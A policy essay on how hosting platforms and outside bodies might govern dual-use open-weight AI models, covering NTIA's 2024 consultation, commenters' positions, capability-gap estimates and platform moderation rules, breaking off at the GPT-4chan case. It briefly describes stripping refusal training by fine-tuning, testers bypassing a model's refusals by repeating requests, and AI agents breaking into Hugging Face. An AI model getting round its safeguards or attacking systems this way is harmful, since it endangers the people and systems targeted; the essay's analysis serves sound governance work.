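# Hosting platforms and outside bodies in the governance of dual-use open-weight AI models

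## How open-weight models are published and who could control their availability

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are numbers, set during training, that determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware and change how it behaves. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi are open-weight models. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers use them through a website or a programming interface.

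Most users get open-weight models from hosting platforms, which store models uploaded by others and let people search for and download them. Hugging Face is the main one. In February 2024 the US government asked the public whether such platforms should carry models that fail safety standards, who should set those standards, and whether bodies outside government should help it oversee open weights. The answers depend on how a model gets from its developer to its users and who could stop it along the way.

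### Weights, derivatives and the permanence of release

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla's staff checked sixteen notable releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none came with the data recipe that the stricter definition requires. However, the weights are usually enough for someone who wants to use or alter a model.

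Users can alter an open-weight model in several ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller dataset to change its behavior. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but somewhat reduces quality. Pruning deletes some of the weights, and merging combines several models into one. Each method produces a derivative model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that ran the 2024 consultation, noted in its final report that these techniques take much less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. The same is true of removing safeguards. Someone can fine-tune a model until it stops refusing harmful requests and then share the result, often under a tag such as "uncensored" or "abliterated".

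A developer that publishes weights also gives up most of its means of control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that a closed developer can monitor for misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear, ban users and withdraw the model. An open-weight release permanently removes those options. The remaining protection is mostly refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI's testers rarely needed to reverse the training. One Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused their hacking tasks, and they got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

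A developer can also release a model without a hosting platform. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party can shut the exchange down. But GitHub pointed out to NTIA that most things posted on the internet stay obscure until some platform helps people find them. I think both points are right. Taking a model off a platform does nothing about the copies people already have, but it can reduce the number of people who come across one.

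### From the developer to the user

Meta's Llama models are a good example because so much has happened to them after release. While Meta is training a model, it makes nearly every decision itself, including which data to filter out, which dangers to test for, and whether to release the model in stages or at all. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) maps the companies and people involved from that point on, as well as the suppliers of data and computing power that come before the developer. The map came out of a workshop held by GitHub and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society.

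Meta uploads its model files to Hugging Face. A developer can attach a model card (a page describing the model), an acceptable use policy and a license. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) treats these as informational, normative and legal forms of control, and proposes strengthening all three. They are all hard to enforce, because a developer that cannot see who is running its model will seldom learn that somebody has broken the terms.

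When a model is uploaded, the platform can refuse the files, test them, or require documentation before listing them. It can also gate the model by making users accept terms, identify themselves or get approval before they download it. Once the model is listed, the platform decides how easy it is to find. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that downloads on Hugging Face are very uneven. It used the platform's own logs, which were available because four of the paper's nine authors worked there. A sample of 2,875 heavily downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. More than a million others had fewer than 200 downloads each and together made up about 2.4%. A platform could therefore cover a large share of ordinary use by examining a few thousand models. This would offer less reassurance about rare, severe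 harms, since a handful of downloads by the wrong people might be enough to cause them.

The download is the last point at which the platform can learn who is taking a copy. The user then needs software to run the model. When the first LLaMA came out in early 2023, Meta's code was written for an Nvidia graphics processor, and a sufficiently powerful one cost $1,599 or more. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp, a free program that used quantized weights to fit a model with 7 billion parameters (individual weights) into the memory of an ordinary computer. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) describes how the project later added a tool for converting files from Hugging Face's format and features for downloading models straight from the platform, and how its founding team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Hugging Face is now involved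 in storing the models, converting them and loading them onto users' machines. This gives it more influence than it would have if it only stored files, although llama.cpp is open source and users can load files from anywhere.

Other people also modify Llama and upload the results. Srikumar and colleagues mention Vicuna, which is a fine-tuned Llama, and Meditron, which is a version for medicine. Much of this work is repackaging, and it can reach more people than the original developers do. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues attributed 16.4% of downloads to a single account, lmstudio-community, which prepares other developers' models for the desktop program LM Studio. DeepSeek's own account accounted for 9.6%. One compressed version of a small Llama 3.2 model that a third party uploaded accounted for 1.0% by itself.

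These copies have their own pages, so removing Meta's page would leave them in place. Finding them all is hard. According to earlier research reviewed in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. Longpre and colleagues had to hire annotators to work out, among other things, which models derived from which, because Hugging Face's records often lacked this information.

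Copies also circulate outside the platform. Ollama, another program for running models at home, has its own registry of models to download. Users can also put files on mirror sites, send them to each other or share them over BitTorrent, and neither Meta nor Hugging Face can control those copies. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, whose operators can still respond to a takedown request. When someone runs a small model on a laptop, there is no data center operator to receive such a request.

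Several parties can intervene against misuse such as the creation of nonconsensual intimate imagery. According to Srikumar and colleagues, the developer can screen its training data, the people who adapt the model can add filters, and the hosting platform can ban models made to produce such images. App makers can detect misuse and take reports from users, and social networks can limit the spread of the images. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) also divides responsibility among developers, adapters, hosting services and application developers. When responsibility is divided this way, each party may leave the work to the others, and Srikumar and colleagues cite studies suggesting that this happens.

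### Hosting a model and running it

A company that runs a model receives every request on its own servers, so it can monitor use, filter the outputs and cut off users who abuse the model, much as the developer of a closed model can. A company that only stores the model's files can see when they are downloaded, but not how the model is used afterwards.

The three best-known platforms combine these services differently. Srikumar and colleagues list GitHub as sharing components, Civitai as enabling inference (running a model to get outputs) and Hugging Face as doing both. GitHub mainly hosts software, and its *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) reports some 1.6 million repositories on the platform with components for AI development. Civitai specializes in image generation, and its users can generate images on the site or download the models. A rule about monitoring use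 would therefore affect Civitai and the part of Hugging Face that runs models, but would have very little effect on GitHub. It also wouldn't cover people who download a model and run it on their own computers.

Hugging Face hosts by far the most models of the three. In September 2026 it had more than 3 million models and 18 million users, and over 200,000 companies used it, according to NVIDIA's announcement that it had agreed to buy the platform (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Longpre and colleagues had counted 1.88 million models in August 2025, so the total grew by an average of roughly 3,000 models a day. Staff could not examine each of those by hand, so any check on every upload would have to be mostly automatic.

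### The questions of February 2024

The government's questions concerned only some of these models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels). The model must also have at least tens of billions of parameters, work across a wide range of contexts, and be one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

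The definition's size requirement excludes most of the models people download. Longpre and colleagues report that the average model downloaded before late 2022 had 217 million parameters. The average for 2025 was 17 times the 2020 level, but that is probably still only a few billion. The phrase about easy modification broadens the definition. A large model that refuses to help with a cyberattack can still meet it if a little fine-tuning would make the model comply, so testing the model only as uploaded would not determine whether it qualifies.

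The order directed the Commerce Department to consult the public, which it did through NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. In item 7(e), NTIA first asked what part platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub should play in making dual-use models "more or less available". That wording could cover gating and search ranking as well as removal. NTIA then asked, "Should hosting services host models that do not meet certain safety standards?" It also asked who should prescribe those standards.

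Item 7(d) covered the government's role in setting measures of risk, writing standards for good practice, and supporting or restricting the availability of weights. Sub-question (i) was whether other "government or non-government bodies, currently existing or not," should support the government in this, and whether the answer should vary by sector. These questions depend on each other, since a platform cannot enforce a safety standard until someone has written one and has a way to test against it.

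In its later report, NTIA judged the dangers of open weights by marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing tools already allow. It also compared future releases with the open-weight models already in circulation, since restrictions are most effective before a model is released. The agency acknowledged that researchers mostly study models after release, so the evidence that would justify restricting one may arrive too late.

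### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The time open models take to catch up with closed ones indicates what people will soon be uploading to hosting platforms. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag for the leading open-weight models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

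His figures show no steady trend in the gap. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. The true lag would be longer if laboratories had reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, which they may have. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, put it at roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

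Cybersecurity is closer to what the executive order was meant to address. On October 16, 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in this area (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's index of hacking ability. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) place it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models by then scored 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

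In its July analysis, AISI had reached a similar figure by a different method, testing models on hacking tasks and attacks on simulated networks. It found a gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Even if the gap between open-weight and closed models stays constant, open-weight models become more dangerous as closed ones improve. In February 2024, the notable open-weight releases were models like Llama 2 and Mixtral. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3 had built working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users.

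The gap eases the difficulty that NTIA described, because closed models give some warning of what open-weight models will be able to do a few months later. The warning is imperfect, and in July AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made that spring. By December one open-weight model had reached about that level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model, whose weights had been public since November, did about as well on three new simulated networks as the closed Claude model, which Anthropic had released in June.

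## What companies and civil society told the US government, and what it decided

In March 2024, companies, research groups and advocacy organizations responded to the government's request for comment. NTIA counted 332 written comments, while the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* reports 362.

Commenting was voluntary, and many commenters had a stake in the outcome. Hugging Face's business depends on hosting models, Meta was the best-known American company releasing them, and GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which also commented. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, chose 31 comments to summarize, and most of them favored openness. The number of comments on each side is therefore poor evidence of who was right. The comments are more useful as a record of what each organization already did,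 what it would accept, and what it conceded against its own interest.

### What Hugging Face and GitHub answered

NTIA had asked whether platforms should host models that fail safety standards. Hugging Face replied that "use and utility are contextual" and described its existing practices. It let developers control access to their models, for example by gating them. It encouraged documentation for everything and required it for anything with more than 10,000 downloads. Its content guidelines covered specific problems, such as breaches of consent and the use of models for intentional harm. Hugging Face added that many uploads are purely research artifacts. It did not say whether it would host a model that failed a safety standard.

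The documentation rule is the only one of these measures with a numerical threshold, and it is a weak safeguard against severe misuse. It requires a description of the model but doesn't require anyone to test what the model can do. It also takes effect only after people have downloaded the model thousands of times, and most models on the platform never reach that threshold.

Elsewhere in its comment, Hugging Face said it was wary of a pass-or-fail test because it considered the science of evaluating models too immature to settle questions of access. Its own past decisions about whether to keep a model on its platform had also depended on the training data, how the model was developed and the context of its use. It thought the most pressing new harm was nonconsensual intimate imagery. It pointed out that the most worrying models were far smaller than the government's definition of a dual-use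 model required, and that a developer with moderate resources could train one from scratch.

However, Hugging Face conceded that platforms could drastically reduce the availability of a model that turned out to be dangerous. They could add warnings, steer users to a safer model, gate the files or remove them. The company also compared models designed for harm to malware and said that its content policies applied to them.

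Hugging Face wanted the United States to make one organization accountable for metrics, standards and requirements. It considered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, well placed for that role if Congress funded it properly. In the meantime, Hugging Face suggested that developers voluntarily disclose which repeatable tests they had run.

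GitHub (2024) argued that a model becomes widely available only when people discover it, so someone should monitor how models spread through social media, app stores and software projects. It offered to share data with the government. But it wanted regulation to focus on complete AI systems and their uses, because a model's effects depend on the tools, filters and instructions that surround it. The number of possible users also matters, since few people can fine-tune a model, more can run one, and far more can use a finished app. GitHub therefore asked for close scrutiny of apps that make it easy to create deepfakes, whether or not the model inside is open.

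GitHub came closer than Hugging Face to stating a hosting rule. Its policies allowed dual-use material for research and education but prohibited hosting a model that had been "fine-tuned or otherwise modified for malicious ends." The rule depends on the purpose of the modification. A general-purpose model that could plan a serious cyberattack would be allowed if its developer had built it for ordinary programming. A fine-tuned copy that no longer refuses anything is harder to classify, because its uploader can say it is for research.

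GitHub opposed restrictions, but it also asked NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, to say which categories and levels of performance "may weigh against open release." It asked because small developers could not check their own models for the dangers that worried officials. Leading laboratories had published some of their tests, but not the ones they used to argue that open models might need restricting. GitHub wanted public versions of those tests and help with the cost of running them. It also suggested that developers agree on a procedure for announcing recalls, which would reduce harm even though nobody can retrieve every copy.

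### Labels, certificates and limits on release

In response to the question about hosting, Meta wrote that a platform could tell users whether a model had met industry-accepted benchmarks, such as those NIST was developing, and could publish its own safety rankings. Meta did not propose that platforms refuse to host models that failed. It also warned against requiring computing providers to verify their customers' identities. Benchmark results and safety rankings would help a hospital or a bank choose a model carefully, but they would do little to stop an attacker, who could even use a poor safety rating to find a suitable model.

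In its comment, Meta wrote that not every model should be open. It had withheld the weights of Audiobox, which generates speech and other sound, from the general public because people might use it to impersonate others. It had also withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. Meta knew of no way to regain control of published weights that would work against a capable and determined opponent. By its own account, then, the important decision comes before the weights are published, and in 2024 it wanted developers to keep making that decision.

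Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, proposed a voluntary certification scheme that would give developers of open models a legal incentive to test them before release (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024, *Comments of Public Knowledge*). If a model passed, the law would treat its developer as having met its duty of care, and the developer's liability would be about as light as that of an ordinary software company. A developer that skipped certification would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harms, so a victim would not have to prove negligence.

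A platform could also check such a certificate instead of running dangerous tests itself. But fine-tuning can undo the behavior that earned the certificate, so each modified copy would need a new one. The threat of a lawsuit would also do little to deter an anonymous uploader with no assets.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, opposed any restrictions on model weights, citing encryption as its main precedent. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann published PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, with keys longer than US export rules allowed. The government investigated him, eventually dropped the case, and came to accept that limits on lawful distribution hurt American users and companies without keeping encryption from criminals. The Center expected limits on model weights to have the same effects and wanted rules for specific high-risk uses instead.

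Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, doubted that ordinary software was a good guide to open-weight AI. Withers (2024) explained in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that publishing a program's code protects its users because more people can find and fix the bugs. With a powerful AI model, much of the danger comes from people doing harm with a model that works properly, and publication makes its safeguards easier to remove. This answers the analogy with bugs well, but it only partly answers the argument from encryption, which was mostly about whether restrictions can work at all.

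Withers also came closest among these commenters to favoring limits on release. He suggested that while the United States led the field, it might encourage the spread of models about as good as China's or slightly better, and discourage the spread of its most advanced ones. He argued that American weights could otherwise let Chinese laboratories get around US export controls on AI chips. The idea depended on an American lead in open models that has since disappeared. He also expected rising costs and secrecy to make open models fall further behind closed ones, but the gap has shown no steady trend since.

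The forecast by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, has held up better. In its comment, MIRI (2024) expected many more developers to become able to train models comparable to the closed systems of the day. It expected some of them to publish the weights, either to get their models built into other companies' products or because they believed in openness. If so, persuading a few American companies to withhold their weights would not be enough.

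The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, also wanted firmer government action. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, it asked the government to designate "high-risk" and "unacceptable-risk" categories and set matching thresholds and safeguards, but warned that overly strict rules could concentrate the market. Databricks, a data and AI company, instead wanted open weights allowed even for the most capable models.

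### Who left the questions unanswered

Few of these organizations discussed hosting. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) said in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* that they were mainly answering questions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and not question 7, which was NTIA's question on hosting and standards. They did ask for common rules on transparency and accountability for all foundation models, open or closed. The Center for Data Innovation answered question 7 in general terms without discussing what platforms should do.

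On Hugging Face, a developer can review each request for a gated model or have the platform approve every request automatically. The Center argued that a model with automatic approval should count as widely available. That seems right, since such a gate may record who took a copy but keeps nobody out. A rule requiring "gating" would therefore achieve little unless it also specified who must be refused.

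The question about outside bodies got even less attention. Hugging Face answered by explaining why evaluation is difficult, and noted elsewhere that earlier calls for collective boards to decide on releases had gone unanswered. GitHub suggested the Partnership on AI could supply metrics. Meta listed several existing groups whose work the government could build on, including the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks.

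MLCommons told NTIA that developers should remain free to publish weights, partly because open models help people build safety benchmarks. Its safety working group included organizations that published their weights and others that did not. This membership gave MLCommons technical knowledge and a range of views. But MLCommons, a possible author of the standard, had already taken a position on open release and had members whose models would be assessed against it.

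### The marginal-risk argument

Many commenters who disagreed about policy agreed that the danger should be judged by marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which GitHub and Hugging Face both cited, contains the most influential version of this argument. If a model explains how to make a poison, for example, the explanation matters only to the extent that it helps a poisoner more than a library or a search engine would.

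Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for analyzing the risk that open models add. The analyst first identifies a specific threat, including who would carry it out and how, then establishes how large the risk already is without open models and how well existing defenses deal with it. The remaining steps are to look for evidence of what open models add, assess how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the research was too limited to show how much risk open models added.

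Whether the method favored openness depended on the risk being assessed. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They found a substantial added risk for nonconsensual intimate imagery, because open image generators had made it much easier to produce and existing defenses worked poorly.

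The main objection is that if officials compare each new model with those already available, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous. Suppose each new open model makes attackers 5% more effective than the last. No one would ban a model for that, but after ten releases attackers would be about 63% more effective. Comparing open models with closed ones has a similar weakness. Closed models keep improving, so an open model can look harmless beside them and still be far more dangerous than anything the public could download a year earlier.

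The increment is still the right measure of what restricting a single model would achieve. Once nine similar models are in circulation, keeping the tenth off a platform protects almost nobody. But a government also has to decide on a policy for all ten, and for that it should compare the present with a fixed date in the past. The method of Kapoor and colleagues allows this comparison, but someone has to choose the date, and evidence alone cannot settle that choice.

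### NTIA's decision in July 2024

NTIA adopted the marginal-risk approach and made it stricter. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counted a risk only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technologies (including AI models too small for the executive order's definition) and from open weights that were already public. Under the last condition, each new release of open weights can raise the baseline for judging later models. NTIA recognized part of this problem and warned that the existence of unsafe models did not make it wise to distribute another.

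By this test the evidence was thin. NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, helped people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than information on the internet did. It thought the added risk from hacking was unclear and that phishing might be the most important near-term problem. The evidence was stronger for sexual images of children and of nonconsenting adults, but people made those with models of well under 10 billion parameters, which the order's definition left out. Llama 3 8B also had too few parameters to meet the definition, yet it beat Llama 2 70B, which did meet it, on several benchmarks.

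NTIA considered three policies. The government could restrict the release of weights, which might make it harder to design biological weapons and slow rival countries. But restrictions would also reduce safety research, push investment abroad, and leave the danger from models that other countries released. The government could instead monitor the field and prepare to act, which would allow more precise measures but would cost money and burden companies with disclosures. The third option was to accept or promote openness, which would burden developers least but leave officials with less understanding of emerging risks.

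The agency chose monitoring. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also argued that a ban would cut off much of the research needed to settle the question.

NTIA divided the work into collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. In the first stage, the government would support research and encourage or require audits, including audits of closed models, whose abilities predict those of later open ones. For each risk, it would keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each, and a list of possible responses. Next, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds and measure what NTIA called the "policymaking runway," the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. If a threshold was crossed and the risks substantially outweighed the benefits, they would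 consider a response.

An appendix shows how this might work for a weapon that a lone attacker could build. Its sample grid uses two indicators. The first is the education a person needs to build the weapon with a model's help, from a specialized doctorate down to no special training. The second is how hard the materials are to get. If someone needs a doctorate and the materials come only from heavily regulated suppliers, the government does nothing. If a master's degree is enough and the supplier faces no legal restrictions, the government considers restricting the materials or certain models. If an average person could build the weapon with heavily regulated materials, the only option in the grid is to restrict models. NTIA stressed that this was a template and left the real thresholds to specialists.

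One possible response in NTIA's *Recommendations* was for the government to require platforms to ensure that restricted weights were unavailable, or available only in select instances. The agency did not examine in detail whether the government had the legal power to do this. It said that restrictions on access would need significant evidence of risk.

This proposal was narrower than the question NTIA had asked in February. A platform would enforce a restriction that the government had already decided on, so it would need a list of models and a way to recognize copies, but it would not have to judge whether an upload was dangerous. NTIA also gave outside bodies a supporting role, in which independent auditors and researchers could supply evidence while the government set the thresholds and made the decisions. However, the agency admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor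 and respond to many of the risks.

### Federal policy since 2024

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had prompted NTIA's report. NTIA had already delivered the report, which was only advisory. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which left the decision to release a model to its developer and directed the government to create a supportive environment for open models. The plan assigned NTIA to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

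This was close to the policy of promoting openness that NTIA had considered but not chosen a year earlier. But the plan kept some of the monitoring, calling for the Commerce Department to evaluate the most advanced AI systems for national security risks and to study Chinese models for censorship and security weaknesses.

Chinese models have since become the main concern in Congress. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting open-weight Chinese models because the models were cheap, effective and easy to customize (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs called this a security risk and warned that replacing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure,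 and to build up American open models.

In 2024 Withers worried about Chinese laboratories building on American weights. The chairs worried about Americans building on Chinese weights. Their remedy would apply to the organizations using the models, so platforms could still host them. Because it is based on a model's origin, it would bar even a harmless Chinese model from government contracts, while a test for dangerous abilities would treat equally capable American and Chinese models alike.

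### The July 2026 intrusion and the case for defenders

After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued that defenders need open models. NTIA had given two reasons for this view in its 2024 report. A security team can run an open model on its own machines, so it does not have to send sensitive data to another company. And to rehearse an attack realistically, a team needs tools as good as the attacker's. With a closed model, the team may have to send its data to the developer, which may also refuse requests that look like hacking.

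GitHub had argued more broadly that when many independent researchers look for flaws, they find and report more of them, and governments have a harder time keeping flaws secret for use in their own attacks.

These are good reasons to give defenders capable models, but weaker reasons to give them to everyone, because defenders are slower than attackers. A defender has to find the flaw, write a fix and get it onto every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one working method. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox exploited this delay. A platform could try to give security teams early access after properly checking their identities, which would help as long as none of them passed the weights on. The intrusion also shows that a platform asked to restrict access to dangerous models would itself be a target.

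### Whether the missing evidence now exists

Much of what NTIA asked for now exists for hacking. GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks, at about $1,000 each, go well beyond what a search engine offers, which meets NTIA's condition that the risk exceed the risk from other technologies. NTIA also wanted the US government to track the policymaking runway, but in cybersecurity Britain's AISI and Epoch AI now do that instead.

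The comparison with closed models is less certain. How much risk an open model adds depends on how often monitoring and bans on closed models stop a real attacker, and the developers of closed models hold most of the data on this. In 2024 GitHub asked governments to collect crime statistics to help show whether open or closed models were the greater concern. Tests on simulated networks cannot replace these statistics, because they measure what a model can do, not how often criminals succeed with it.

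NTIA's remaining condition is that a new release must add to what is already public. This now weakens the case for restricting models at the current level, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are already public and refusing to host another equally capable model would do little. The case for restricting the next large advance is stronger.

A high score in hacking is not evidence that a model can help an attacker with biological or chemical weapons, which also require materials, equipment and practical skill.

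NTIA's scheme compares evidence with thresholds, but NTIA published only an illustrative grid for one kind of weapon and gave no threshold figure for hacking. Even with better measurements, its report offers no way to decide whether a model that can build a $1,000 browser attack belongs on a public platform.

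## Cases in which platforms removed, restricted or kept a model

Under the scheme NTIA outlined in 2024, a platform would enforce restrictions the government had already decided on. Without a government list, platforms have decided for themselves which models to keep, and they started well before NTIA asked about it.

### The rules of the three platforms

The *Hugging Face Content Policy*, as archived by the monitoring service ConductAtlas, bans sexual content involving minors, nonconsensual sexual content, the disclosure of other people's private information and infringement of intellectual property. It also bars users from uploading content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices," or content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code.

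Taken literally, the ban on generating malicious code is very broad, because any model that programs well can write malware. Hugging Face hosts many such models, so it must read the clause more narrowly. The ban on tools for unauthorized access depends on what the content was designed for, which nobody can tell from the weights alone. ConductAtlas points to a clause that lets Hugging Face moderate content outside its listed categories as machine learning develops. The company can therefore remove almost any model, but uploaders will have trouble predicting whether it will remove theirs.

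The policy emphasizes consent. Hugging Face explained in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) that the law was still changing and that attention to consent would help it avoid enabling harm in the meantime. Consent is a good test for a model that makes sexual images of a real woman who never agreed to them, but it is less useful for a hacking model, which has no identifiable victim until somebody uses it.

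A user reports a model on Hugging Face by clicking a button on its page, choosing a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and writing a description. According to the platform's *Moderation* documentation, this opens a public discussion. The uploader can answer the complaint, and other users can add what they know. But people can also learn of the model from a public complaint, and a person who finds a sexual model of herself may not want to discuss it in front of strangers.

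After reviewing a report, Hugging Face can ask the uploader to change the model, stop ranking it, tag it "Not For All Audiences," restrict interactions with it, or remove it. It can also suspend or close the uploader's account. An uploader who disagrees can complain by email or go to a certified dispute-settlement body. However, ConductAtlas found no deadline for resolving complaints and no promise to warn users before suspending them.

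GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans projects for making nonconsensual intimate imagery or terrorist content, among other things. To decide whether a project breaks the policy, GitHub looks at how the owner has configured and marketed it, what its documentation says, which outside sites the project links to, and what help the maintainers give users. A moderator can gather all of this evidence of the project's purpose without running the software.

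Civitai permits sexual images but shows explicit ones only to users who choose to see them. It bans sexual content involving minors. Until May 2025 it allowed models of real people, as long as users did not make sexual images with them, and it would remove a model if the person depicted asked. It then banned all models made to depict real people.

### GitHub's 2021 policy on exploits

GitHub had to work out a policy on dual-use software before open-weight language models became common. In March 2021, the Vietnamese security researcher Nguyen Jang posted code showing how to break into Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Microsoft had published a fix about a week earlier, but many organizations had not installed it, and attackers were breaking into their servers. GitHub removed the code within hours. Security researchers routinely publish such code so that others can test their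 defenses, and some suspected GitHub of protecting its owner, Microsoft.

GitHub then drafted a new policy, asked for public comment, and adopted a revised version in June 2021. The policy explicitly permits dual-use security research, including working exploits and malware samples. It forbids using GitHub in direct support of an unlawful attack that is causing technical harm, for example by having malware fetch its instructions from a GitHub page. If people are widely abusing a dual-use project, GitHub may put it behind a login or, as a last resort, disable it. GitHub tries to keep such restrictions temporary, tells the project's owner where possible, and allows appeals.

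Unlike Hugging Face's clauses, GitHub's policy is backed by worked examples and a presumption in favor of research. It suits exploits because they lose much of their value as people install the fix, so restricting one for a few weeks can do a lot of good. A model that is good at finding flaws will find new ones after the old ones are fixed, so a platform that restricted it temporarily would have no obvious date for lifting the restriction. The policy also focuses on attacks that use GitHub itself, but an attacker who has downloaded a model no longer needs the platform.

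### Models as content and as tools

Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) examines incidents on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, and explains why platforms have trouble fitting models into rules for content or software. Platforms have long experience of moderating content and some experience of moderating software, but the article argues that a model can "contain" content while also being an open-ended tool.

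Nobody can tell by looking at a model's weights whether it has memorized private information or illegal images from its training data. A moderator checking a photograph has all the evidence in the photograph, but one checking a model has to prompt it and examine its output. Finding nothing illegal may only mean that the moderator tried the wrong prompts. A platform can also automatically recognize a photograph that another user uploads again, but slight further training changes a model's file, so a system that looks for exact copies will miss the new version.

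Rules for tools are based on the tool's purpose, which works for a program that only undresses people in photographs. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so a rule against malicious design, like GitHub's, misses a dangerous model with an innocent description. A ban on any model that could do harm would apply to most capable models.

Gorwa and Veale describe platforms and developers using licenses, restrictions on access and use, automated moderation, and policymaking in public, all of which they consider important but limited. Licenses are hard to enforce, and access restrictions mostly slow down casual users. Automated moderation can handle the volume of uploads, but recognizing what a model contains remains a problem. Policymaking in public, as in GitHub's consultation on exploits, can make a rule clearer and fairer without making it easier to enforce.

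### GPT-4chan

The best-known cases are those that journalists and researchers wrote about. They can help show which kinds of pressure have worked, but not how often platforms act on an ordinary report, how many reports they reject, or how many models they remove without anyone noticing. The share of these cases that ended in removal also doesn't indicate how often platforms remove models, because a controversial removal is more likely to make news than a quiet decision to keep a model.

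In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released the weights of a model called GPT-4chan on Hugging Face. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racist and antisemitic abuse. He had then used the model to run a group of bots on the same board, without telling the other users, and the bots posted tens of thousands of messages. Kilcher also published a video about the experiment.

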